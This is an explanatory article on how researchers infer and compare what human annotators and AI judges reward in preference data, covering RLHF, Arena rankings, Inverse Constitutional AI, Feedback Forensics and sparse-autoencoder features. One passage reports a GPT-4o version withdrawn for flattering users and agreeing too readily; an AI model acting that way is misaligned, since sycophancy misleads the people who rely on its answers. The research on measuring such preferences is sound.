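# Comparing what human annotators and AI judges reward using extracted principles

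## Preference labels and what a comparison of labelers can show

Developers of AI assistants decide which behavior to encourage largely by collecting comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. They collect hundreds of thousands of these choices and use them to train and rank models. Labelers usually don't give reasons for their choices, so researchers have begun to infer which properties of a response labelers reward. Researchers also ask whether crowdworkers, experts, people in different countries and language models acting as judges reward the same properties.

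A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the labeler, a person or a model, chose. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" One response says yes, since meat in a split roll is a sandwich. The other opens with emojis and says that it depends on individual beliefs.

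A labeler might pick the first response because it is definite, because it has no emojis, because the labeler thinks that hot dogs are sandwiches, or because it was on the left of the screen. A single pair cannot show why. Many thousands of pairs can narrow down the reasons, provided that the responses differ in these respects and do not always differ in all of them at once.

### How developers use the labels

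The most consequential use of preference labels is training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each step. The team trained a reward model (their term is "preference model") to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, adjusting it toward responses that the reward model scores highly. They did not define "helpful" or "harmless" for the crowdworkers and mostly let them interpret the words as they saw fit, so the scores reflected whatever the crowdworkers rewarded, including habits of judgment that nobody at the company had in mind.

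A reward model predicts which response labelers will choose but doesn't explain why. Movva and colleagues trained reward models on several public datasets and measured how well they separated chosen from rejected responses, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.766, which is well above chance but means that a good deal of what labelers do is either noise or something the model doesn't capture. Not knowing why labelers prefer a response can have serious practical consequences. As an example, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, cite the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT because it flattered users excessively and agreed with them too readily.

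Labels also rank finished models. The best-known ranking is Arena, a public website that earlier went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models that the site draws, under the headings "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may carry on the conversation and then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Only after the vote do the names of the models appear. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one score and sets the probability that one beats another at

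1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the first model's score minus the second's. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that the stronger model wins about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million. All of them feed into one number per model, so a model that wins through neat formatting and a model that wins by being right can end up with the same score.

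Human labels take money and time to collect, so developers began asking language models for them. An AI judge is a language model that receives a prompt and two responses and picks the one it judges better. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes judges such as GPT-4 as a scalable approximation of human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to obtain, and Chiang and colleagues name two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, that use GPT-4 this way. Developers have also used AI judges in training. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model to judge harmlessness.

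An AI judge's written instructions shape its labels. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes instructions for choosing which of two answers to a Reddit question readers are more likely to upvote. The instructions add that people often upvote answers that are helpful, relevant, interesting or entertaining. The judge's task is therefore to predict other people's choices, and the instructions already include a partial explanation of those choices. If the judge favors entertaining answers, that preference may come from the model or from the wording of the instructions.

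Language models also serve as trait annotators, a role that is easy to confuse with judging. To learn whether labelers like verbose responses, researchers must first know which response in each pair is more verbose, and they usually have a language model mark it. A trait annotator measures a property of the responses without judging which is better.

### What belongs to the labeler

Movva and colleagues write the probability of a preference pair as a product of three factors. With p for the prompt, A and B for the two responses and y for the label:

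Pr(p, A, B, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(A, B | p) × Pr(y | p, A, B)

From left to right, the factors are the probability of the prompt, the probability of the two responses given the prompt, and the probability of the labeler's choice given the prompt and responses. Only the last factor describes the labeler. But any summary of a dataset, such as how often the longer response wins, averages the labeler's choices over prompts and responses that depend on the other two factors. Two groups that would agree on every pair can therefore produce different summaries because they saw different pairs.

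The formula treats each pair as independent of the others. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and real collections depart from it. On Arena, the same person writes the prompt and casts the vote, so a change in who uses the site changes two factors at once, the prompts and the votes. The odds of drawing each model also change as models join and leave the site, and Chiang and colleagues deliberately collected more votes on pairs of models with similar performance, where each vote is most informative. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected one batch from their initial models, a second by sampling several responses and keeping those that an early preference model scored highly, and a third from models that they retrained roughly every week on new feedback. Crowdworkers late in the project were therefore choosing between better responses than those early on, partly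 because of what earlier crowdworkers had chosen.

The factorization leads to a distinction between preferences that a dataset can measure and those it can't. A preference is measurable if the paired responses differ on the relevant trait, so that a label could reward it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate responses hardly ever produces the religious reply, people have almost no chance to choose it, and later analysis of the labels won't show who would have.

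Zhang and colleagues checked how often this happens by drawing sets of four responses to everyday prompts. They sampled each response independently from the same model, as is standard. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained at least one response that leaned toward traditional values. When they instead asked for four responses at once that represent diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

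They then tested how this difference affects training. They built three versions of the PRISM dataset with the same prompts but different responses, and had one AI judge label all three, always in favor of a given value. In two versions, the responses were sampled independently, from one model or from 21. Models fine-tuned on either version came closer to the chosen value than the untrained originals only about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on the third version, whose responses were deliberately varied, beat the originals around 70 to 90% of the time. The labeler's preference was the same in all three versions, but it had almost no effect in the first two. The same judge also did the final scoring, so its errors affect the absolute rates more than the gap between versions.

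An expressed preference is a trait that predicts which response the labelers chose. On Arena, Movva and colleagues estimate that headings, lists and bold type raise a response's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points among responses of equal length. They claim only a correlation. Voters may like formatting for its own sake, or the models that format heavily may also give better answers. A model in training can learn the correlation either way, so developers have less reason to care which explanation is right.

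Labelers may show little preference about a trait even when the responses they compare differ in it. In Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, about 12% of pairs differ in whether the answer depends on the user's circumstances, but this difference moves the predicted win rate by only one point. A trait that never varies between responses also yields no effect, so telling the two cases apart requires checking the responses.

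### The datasets

Eight collections supply most of the evidence in this field. They include HH-RLHF, which contains choices made by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and PRISM, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). MultiPref has several labels for every pair. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains pairs from Reddit, and the Tulu 3 mixture combines preference data for training an open model.

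| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Where the responses came from | Who labeled | What the data record about the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors to the site | Two anonymous models that the site draws | The visitor who wrote the prompt | IP address; no demographic profile |
| MultiPref | Mostly users, via earlier datasets such as Arena and HH-RLHF | New samples from language models | Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo for each pair | Type of labeler |
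| PRISM | Participants, often on values or controversial topics | 21 models; up to four responses in the first turn | The participant, by rating each response | Pseudonymous ID and detailed profile |
| Community Alignment | Researchers for some opening prompts, annotators for the rest | Mainly a model with instructions to give diverse responses | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | ID and demographic details |
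| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's own models | The crowdworker in the conversation | No link from label to person |
| Reddit/SHP | Reddit users | Comments by other Reddit users | Readers, through upvotes | Vote totals only |
| AlpacaEval | A fixed set of instructions | Models under evaluation | GPT-4 as AI judge | Name of the judge |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Several pooled sources | Language models, including the one in training | Mostly an AI judge | No individual people |

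Preference labels mean different things in different datasets. In the half of HH-RLHF that concerns harm, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and were told to choose the more harmful response. In PRISM, participants rated responses by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the interface recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. Later researchers derived pairs from these ratings, not from direct choices between two responses. Movva and colleagues, for instance, paired the top-rated response with the bottom-rated one and treated the rest as ties. When collecting PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told every model to stay within 50 words so that length would not drive the ratings.

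On Reddit, the "labeler" is a crowd whose members may have read different comments at different times. To get a clear signal, Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one.

The number of annotators per dataset varies just as much. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators in HH-RLHF and Chiang and colleagues count 143. Either way, a very small group produced one of the field's standard datasets.

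Studies can use the same dataset name for different data. For their Arena analysis, Findeis and colleagues sampled 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. Movva and colleagues also report results for Arena, but they combined two larger releases and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate the choice between responses to those questions. Some disagreement between the two sets of results would therefore not be surprising.

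### Four ways to compare

The most controlled comparison is cross-annotation, in which different labelers judge the same pairs of responses. Because the prompts and responses are identical, any difference in the labels comes from the labelers or from chance. MultiPref is cross-annotated and has two labels of each human type for every pair, so it also shows how large chance differences are. Findeis and colleagues measured how strongly each trait went with being chosen, on a scale from −1 to 1, and found that two sets of labels from the same type of human labeler differed by at most 0.02. A gap between experts and an AI judge needs to be clearly larger than that to be evidence of a real difference. Cross-annotation loses some realism, because the labelers judge answers to questions they did not ask, whereas an Arena visitor knows what the question was for.

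Comparing subgroups within one dataset keeps the recruitment, interface and pool of models the same, but not the prompts if people write their own. In PRISM, older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones, and women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the problem this causes: if men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 is poor on that topic, men will seem to dislike GPT-4. As a partial remedy, they looked for cases where different people had asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked some version of "Does God exist?" People still differed in their preferences across such clusters. By design, Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that were each labeled by at least ten people, so comparing countries or age groups on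 those prompts comes close to cross-annotation.

Comparing whole datasets holds the least fixed, because all three factors change together and only the measuring instrument stays the same. Movva and colleagues used one trait annotator to mark the same list of traits in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Whatever the cause, this matters to someone who plans to train on a mixture of the three, because the labels will conflict on this trait. It is weak evidence about the people who gave the labels, because the response pairs can differ even when annotators get the same instructions. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators, in the same words, to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while those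 in Community Alignment differ in content, such as whether they offer practical suggestions or advice about mindset.

The remaining design follows one labeler across kinds of prompt. Findeis and colleagues split the Arena votes by writing task and found that conciseness was associated with winning for professional emails (0.10 on the same scale) and with losing for song lyrics (−0.12). An AI judge under fixed instructions is the same labeler for every task, but Arena's voters may differ, since the people who want lyrics may not be the people who want help with an email. The responses also change with the prompts, since a model that writes long songs may write short emails. The design can still show that a single figure for "Arena voters and conciseness" would average opposite tendencies, weighted by how many people came for each task.

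## Extracting written principles and scoring them against each labeler's choices

To compare labelers, researchers need a description of what each one rewards, in words that a person can check. One way to get such a description is to have a language model write it. In *Constitutional AI*, people wrote the principles and a model followed them when it labeled responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this. They start from labels that already exist and look for a short list of principles that would lead a model to the same choices. They state the goal as an optimization problem:

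maximize agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over constitutions c with at most n principles

Here p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that a language model M gives after reading the constitution c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. The limit n keeps the constitution readable, but a few sentences cannot cover every consideration behind thousands of choices.

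### From single pairs to a constitution

Nobody can search through all possible lists of sentences, so Findeis and colleagues approximate the answer in five steps.

1. Generate. A language model sees one preference pair with its label and proposes several principles that could explain the choice. For the hot dog question, it might propose "select the response that takes a clear position" or "select the response without emojis". The default is two differently worded prompts per pair, because the wording affects whether the model proposes rules about good features or bad ones.
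2. Cluster. Many pairs give rise to nearly the same principle. An embedding model turns each principle into a vector, and the k-means algorithm groups vectors that lie close together.
3. Sample. The method keeps one principle from each cluster, at random, and drops the rest as duplicates.
4. Test. A language model, acting as trait annotator, applies every remaining principle to every pair. For each principle it answers that the first response fits better, that the second does, or that the principle is not relevant. The researchers then compare these votes with the original labels.
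5. Filter and rank. The method discards principles that are relevant on fewer than 10% of pairs (the default) and those that do not help to recover the labels. It ranks the others by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones, and the top n become the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues set n to five because accuracy improved little beyond that in a trial on data made from three known rules. The ranking scores each principle alone, but the goal is to optimize the list as a whole. Five individually strong principles may all describe the same preference, so the method includes an optional extra round of clustering among the top-ranked principles.

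A language model reads the constitution and labels the pairs again. The share of original labels it recovers, called the reconstruction accuracy, measures how much of the data the constitution captures.

### Tests with known rules and flipped labels

The first tests used artificial data for which the researchers knew the right answer. They made three sets of 30 pairs, each based on three rules. The rules for one set had nothing to do with quality: prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The rules for another favored truthful, helpful and polite answers. The last set used the same pairs as that one, with every label reversed.

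They then used AlpacaEval, in which four people had labeled each of 648 pairs. They took the majority label, extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and measured accuracy on 65 others. They repeated this with all labels flipped. The table gives the average reconstruction accuracy over six runs, alongside the same model's accuracy without a constitution.

| Labels | Model | With constitution | Without |
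|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial: cats, green, lemon | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| Artificial: truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92.2% | 100% |
| Artificial: the same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.4% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval, original | GPT-4o | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.5% | 35.9% |

On the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o predicted the annotators' choices slightly less accurately with the constitution than without it. Its judgments already matched most of the annotators' preferences, and the constitution's five sentences contained less information about those preferences than GPT-4o had learned in training. High reconstruction accuracy on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the principles are right, since a model could score well while ignoring them.

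Flipping the labels removes this advantage, and the constitution then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 40 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, stayed below chance with the same constitutions, apparently because it could not follow instructions that ran against its training. On the full dataset, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the gain was smaller, from 34% to 61%. A small reward model fine-tuned on the 65 flipped pairs reached only 38%, though the researchers expect a reward model with plenty of data to beat a constitution.

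Some of the 66% on the flipped test could come from a general reversal of the judge's usual answers. A judge that inverts those answers scores 72% on the flipped labels without any principles. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles contrary to a model's usual preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which also reverses choices that the principles don't cover. The test with cats and ice cream avoids this problem, but it is small, and the researchers scored it on the same 30 pairs that had produced the principles.

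They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Picking principles at random from the clusters, without testing or filtering them, cut accuracy from 87% to 52% on the cats-and-ice-cream data and from 66% to 41% on flipped AlpacaEval. Leaving duplicates in had smaller, mixed effects. A language model can evidently propose plausible reasons easily, and most of the method's accuracy comes from checking them against the labels.

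Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that some principles are far too specific because each comes from a single pair. One of theirs was to select the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The relevance filter would remove this principle, but it may already have replaced a better one from its cluster.

They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles and kept the principle nearest the center of each cluster. In another version, they grouped pairs that differed in similar ways and wrote principles from three pairs at a time. Their best variants raised accuracy from 92% to 94% on artificial data and from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs that an existing rating scale had clearly separated. On 500 ordinary pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, accuracy stayed at about 61%.

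As a control, Henneking and Beger gave the judge an irrelevant constitution, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, and it still recovered 56.6% of the HH-RLHF labels. With the extracted principles, it recovered about four percentage points more, which is not far above sampling error for 500 test pairs.

### Why two constitutions are hard to compare

Comparing two labelers by reading their extracted constitutions side by side can be misleading, because one set of labels can produce many constitutions. In the AlpacaEval experiments with the original labels, principles that favored verbose or redundant responses appeared in three of the six runs. A reader comparing a constitution from one of those runs with one from the other three could easily conclude that they described different people.

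Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, ran the method on the same PRISM data with two language models, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o mini. The two constitutions recovered 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out labels, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, but they contained different principles. The first included principles about understanding the user's concern and embodying a character's traits, while the second included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on managing cash flow.

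A principle can fit the labels even if it motivated none of the labelers. Findeis and colleagues add that the absence of a harmful principle from a constitution proves little, because the method may never have proposed it.

Asking a language model how similar two constitutions are can give unreliable scores. When Henneking and Beger tried this on a scale from 1 to 10, a constitution compared with itself scored 5.8.

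Another approach is to extract principles from one labeler's choices and use them to predict another's. Findeis and colleagues did this for two Arena users who had cast 12 and 9 votes. On the second user's votes, that user's own constitution reached 94% agreement, the other user's reached 80%, and GPT-4o without a constitution reached 89%. The result illustrates the idea, but it is weak evidence on whether the two people really differed, because each of the nine votes is worth 11 points and there was no separate test set.

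### A fixed list of traits

Findeis and several of the same colleagues later addressed the problem in *Feedback Forensics*, which keeps the testing step but replaces open-ended generation with a fixed list of traits. It compares the trait annotator's votes with the labels of every labeler under study, so different wording of the principles can no longer cause differences in the results.

The researchers report results for 40 traits, such as "is more verbose", "refuses to answer the question" and "agrees with user even if factually incorrect". They collected these traits from published work on language model behavior, online discussions of how models differ, and the output of automatic methods, including Inverse Constitutional AI. The results cannot show a preference that is not on the list, although users of the toolkit can turn trait generation back on. Another way around this limit is to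 discover features from the data with sparse autoencoders and then score every labeler on the same features.

Feedback Forensics scores each trait with three quantities. Relevance is the share of pairs for which the trait annotator picked one response instead of answering "both" or "neither". Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

where p_observed is the share of pairs on which trait and label pick the same response, among those where both made a choice, and p_chance is the agreement expected from guessing. Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance.

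The researchers set p_chance to 0.5 in the strength calculation because the toolkit shuffles the order in which the trait annotator sees the responses. If a labeler picks the left-hand response 80% of the time without reading it, the trait votes will still split evenly between left and right, so the labeler and the trait annotator will agree on 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the pairs. A labeler's habit of favoring one side therefore cannot look like a preference for a trait.

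Suppose there are 1,000 pairs without tied labels. The trait annotator marks "is more polite" as applying to 800 of them, and the labeler chose the more polite response in 500 and the less polite one in 300. Observed agreement is 500/800 = 0.625, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.25. Relevance is 800/1,000 = 0.8, and strength is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

There is a shorter way to the same number. Write m for the matches, k for the mismatches and N for all pairs. With chance agreement at 0.5,

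κ = 2m/(m + k) − 1 = (m − k)/(m + k).

Relevance is (m + k)/N, so the two factors of m + k cancel and

strength = (m − k)/N.

In the example this gives (500 − 300)/1,000 = 0.20. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks its principles by the numerator, correct votes minus incorrect ones. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps the ranking within a dataset the same and makes scores comparable between datasets of different sizes. The identity is exact only when there are no tied labels, because kappa leaves out pairs on which the labeler made no choice.

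Strength is an average in which each pair counts as +1, −1 or 0, so its standard error is at most 1/√N, or about 0.01 for 10,000 pairs, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.1 for 100. Comparisons of small groups need to account for this error first.

A low strength can come from a weak preference that applies to many pairs or a strong one that applies to few. On Arena, "is more verbose" applies to 96% of pairs and has a kappa of 0.16, which gives a strength of 0.16. Refusing to answer applies to only 7% of pairs, so its strength is just −0.05, even though its kappa is −0.75 and voters nearly always pick the response that doesn't refuse. Kappa better shows how labelers treat refusals, while strength better reflects how much a trait matters across the whole dataset.

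Opposite traits do not always get equal and opposite scores either. The trait annotator judged "is more concise" relevant for 47% of Arena pairs and "is more verbose" relevant for 96%, and their strengths were −0.09 and 0.16 respectively. Since both traits concern length, the difference must come largely from how the annotator interprets the two phrases. Comparing one trait across labelers is therefore safer than comparing two traits for the same labeler.

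### What a list of principles leaves open

A constitution also has to work as a decision rule, but it usually lacks instructions for when its principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters with three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Arena) and six language models. For each of the 18 combinations, they extracted up to 30 principles and applied them to held-out pairs in several ways, including having a language model read the whole constitution and choose a response, and having a trait annotator vote on each principle separately and taking the majority.

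The language model recovered 64.5% of the labels on average, and the majority vote 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, so for about a quarter of pairs the predicted preference depended on which method applied the same principles. Clifford and colleagues suspect that the language model scores higher partly because it fills gaps with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy comes from the model rather than the constitution. The result of the cats-and-dogs control on HH-RLHF also supports this explanation.

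They also tried to improve the principles with a procedure called ICAI+, which tests each candidate on a sample of up to 100 training pairs and drops it early if it rarely applies or often predicts the wrong choice. If a principle is only moderately accurate, a language model rewrites it using examples of where the principle succeeded and failed, often by adding an exception. A typical rewritten principle recommends concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

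Refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.6% and the language model's from 64.5% to 65.5%. Agreement between the two rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. The main gain is that a simple vote count, which anyone can check, is now nearly as accurate as a language model whose reasoning is hidden. Both still get about a third of the labels wrong.

Strength scores each trait alone, so it doesn't require a method for combining principles. It still depends on the trait annotator's votes, which are less stable than one might hope.

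### How reliable is the trait annotator?

Clifford and colleagues gave all six models the same 60 principles and compared their votes. When two models both marked a principle as relevant, they picked the same response in 72.2% of cases for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper's list of contributions also gives 73.0% for the original principles, which does not match its detailed results.) When the same model voted twice, its votes matched 80.5% of the time, even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero.

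Agreement varied a good deal between models. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78 to 80% of votes, about as often as one model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only about 66%. Switching from one strong model to another may therefore matter less than switching to a cheap one.

Checking the accuracy of trait annotations, not just their consistency, requires human judgments of the traits themselves. In *Feedback Forensics*, one of the researchers marked ten traits on 100 Arena pairs without seeing the model's votes, deciding first whether each trait was relevant and then which response showed it more. The table compares these 1,000 judgments with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trait annotator for the toolkit's main results.

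| Trait | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on which response |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Has a more avoidant tone | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Is more concise | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Is more verbose | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Is more polite | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Makes more confident statements | 0.61 | 0.80 |
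| More strictly follows the requested format | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Is more factually correct | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Agreement between the model and the person on which response shows the trait is high for visible properties such as length and refusals. For factual correctness, it is only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Judging correctness can require research, so either the model or the person may have been wrong. Either way, the strengths reported for this trait deserve little confidence. The check also relies on one person, and for rare traits the second column is based on very few pairs.

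Requiring three unanimous votes raised average agreement on the response from 0.86 to 0.91 but tripled the cost, and the researchers decided against it. GPT-4o mini, which Findeis and colleagues had used to annotate traits in an earlier analysis of biases in preference data, reached only 0.68 even with unanimous voting.

If the trait annotator picks the wrong response in a share e of the relevant pairs, regardless of what the labeler chose, some matches become mismatches and vice versa. The measured strength is then the true strength multiplied by 1 − 2e. A true strength of 0.30 would appear as 0.24 with a 10% error rate and as 0.15 with a 25% error rate.

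If researchers used the better annotator for crowdworkers and the worse one for an AI judge, the two would seem to differ by 0.09 even if their preferences were identical. The largest gap that Findeis and colleagues found between any human group and the AI judge on MultiPref was 0.08. A comparison should therefore use the same trait annotator, with the same prompt, for every labeler. The errors then shrink all strengths alike, and the labelers stay in the same order.

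Published strength estimates can differ substantially between instruments. In the earlier analysis, GPT-4o mini tested the principle "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on PRISM. The principle matched 57.7% of the labels and applied to 96.9% of pairs, giving a strength of about 0.15. In *Feedback Forensics*, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured "is more verbose" on PRISM and found a strength of 0.26. The wording, the model and the selection of pairs all differed, so the gap between the two strengths is not evidence about PRISM's participants.

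Using one annotator does not remove every error. Findeis and colleagues found that the trait annotator tended to call the same responses factually correct, well structured, verbose and confident. These properties may really go together, but the annotator may also take neat formatting as a sign of correctness. In that case, the more a labeler likes formatting, the more they would seem to value correctness, so the error would not cancel out.

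The annotator's inconsistency also limits how small a difference is worth interpreting. If one vote in five changes at random between two runs, the strength of a trait that applies to every pair will typically move by about 0.01 on 10,000 pairs, 0.03 on 1,000 and 0.09 on 100. Researchers can measure the actual movement by running the annotator twice, and they should not interpret gaps that are no larger.

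The difference of at most 0.02 between two sets of labels from the same type of human labeler on MultiPref doesn't settle the question. Both sets were scored with the same trait votes, so the difference reflects variation among the people but not in the votes. This matters little when comparing labelers who judged the same pairs, because the annotator's random errors in the votes affect them all. Labelers who judged different pairs don't share those errors, so comparing them requires a wider margin.

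## Finding rewarded features with sparse autoencoders on text embeddings

Movva and colleagues avoid the limits of a fixed trait list by starting from the responses. Their method, WIMHF (short for the title of their paper), finds how the paired responses in a dataset tend to differ, briefly describes each difference, and estimates whether labelers reward it. It uses a language model only to describe features that a numerical procedure has already found.

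### What an embedding difference contains

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI embedding model that turns each response into 1,536 numbers. For every preference pair, they subtract one list from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's cancels out much of what the two have in common. For example, both answers to the hot dog question are about sandwiches, so the subtraction removes most of that shared topic and leaves the differences in emojis and hedging.

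This difference contains a good deal of information about the label. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, predicts the label from the 1,536 differences with an average AUC of 0.703 over five datasets. Reward models for the same datasets averaged 0.766. AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a random pair that response A won above a random pair that response B won, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

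The regression's weights belong to numbered coordinates, and a developer can't act on a large weight on coordinate 817 without knowing what that coordinate represents. Movva and colleagues checked whether the coordinates have describable meanings. They had a language model describe the 32 that varied most, and on average about 13 of the descriptions passed a statistical check. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the coordinates with the directions along which the data vary most, but only about 5 of its first 32 directions passed.

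### Thirty-two features, about four at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each difference as a sum of a few reusable parts:

e_Δ ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_32·d_32

The directions d_1 to d_32 are the same for the whole dataset, and each pair has its own numbers z_1 to z_32. Training adjusts the network so that the sum comes close to the original difference while most of the z's are zero. For a batch of B pairs, the network keeps the 4B largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a pair has about four active features on average, though the number varies. Two responses usually differ in only a few describable ways, and a network that has to rebuild each difference from a few parts tends to learn parts that match those ways.

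Movva and colleagues changed the usual SAE design in two ways. Most SAEs allow only positive values, which would require one feature for "response A uses emojis" and another for "response B uses emojis". They allow negative values as well, so one feature covers both cases, and its sign shows which response has more of the trait. They also used far fewer features than the tens of thousands that are common for studying the inside of a language model. Increasing the number to 128 did not improve prediction of the labels, and a larger share of the features repeated one another. However, on Community Alignment, 128 features included 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 among 32 features, so a researcher looking for narrow preferences has reason to use more.

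The sparse autoencoder is trained without the labels, so a team can run it on candidate responses before paying anyone to judge them and find out which preferences the data can measure. For the same reason, the features are useful for comparing labelers, since experts, crowdworkers and AI judges who labeled the same pairs are all scored on the same features. Two extracted constitutions, by contrast, may differ only because the language model proposed different sentences, as the previous section described.

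A new training run could still produce a different set of features. Movva and colleagues repeated the procedure on HH-RLHF with another random seed, and again with another embedding model, and matched each feature to the one in the other run with the most similar description. One run had "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice", and the other had "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information". This is reassuring, but there are only a few such examples, and every feature has a nearest match, even if it is a poor one. Training one SAE and scoring every labeler on it ensures that all labelers are compared on the same features.

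### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues draw five pairs from the 5% where the feature's value is highest and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes response A from response B in all five. The description must fit response A by itself, which explains odd names such as "does not discuss food, cuisine, or cooking-related experiences". They repeat this with different examples until they have five candidate names.

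A smaller model, the trait annotator, then tests each candidate description on 300 held-out pairs where the feature is active, marking whether the description fits response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The candidate with the highest fidelity becomes the feature's name, but the researchers discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many features. About 20 of the 32 features survived in an average dataset.

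With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass the test, and it accounts for 3% of the variation in the feature. Average fidelity was 0.33, partly because an annotator with three possible answers cannot reproduce a continuous value exactly, and partly because a name captures only some of what makes its feature active. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of values before drawing conclusions.

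### From a coefficient to a win rate

To find out what labelers reward, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β·z + γ·x), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y is 1 if the labeler chose response A, z is the value of the feature, and x is the difference in word count. Both z and x are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Including x keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it is correlated with longer answers. Without x, several of the strongest apparent preferences just reflect length.

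A one-standard-deviation increase in z multiplies the odds of choosing response A, p/(1 − p), by e^β. (The paper has "log-odds" here by mistake.) The resulting change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. For example, a β of −0.5 multiplies the odds by 0.61. Odds of 1 then fall to 0.61, so the probability falls from 50% to 0.61/1.61, or 38%, a loss of 12 points. A response that would otherwise win 80% of the time falls to 71%, a loss of 9 points.

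Movva and colleagues report a different quantity, the win-rate change. They drop the pairs on which the feature is inactive, replace z with its sign, and refit the regression. They then compute the average change in the predicted chance of choosing response A when the sign flips from negative to positive, meaning that the trait is present only in A instead of only in B, and length stays the same.

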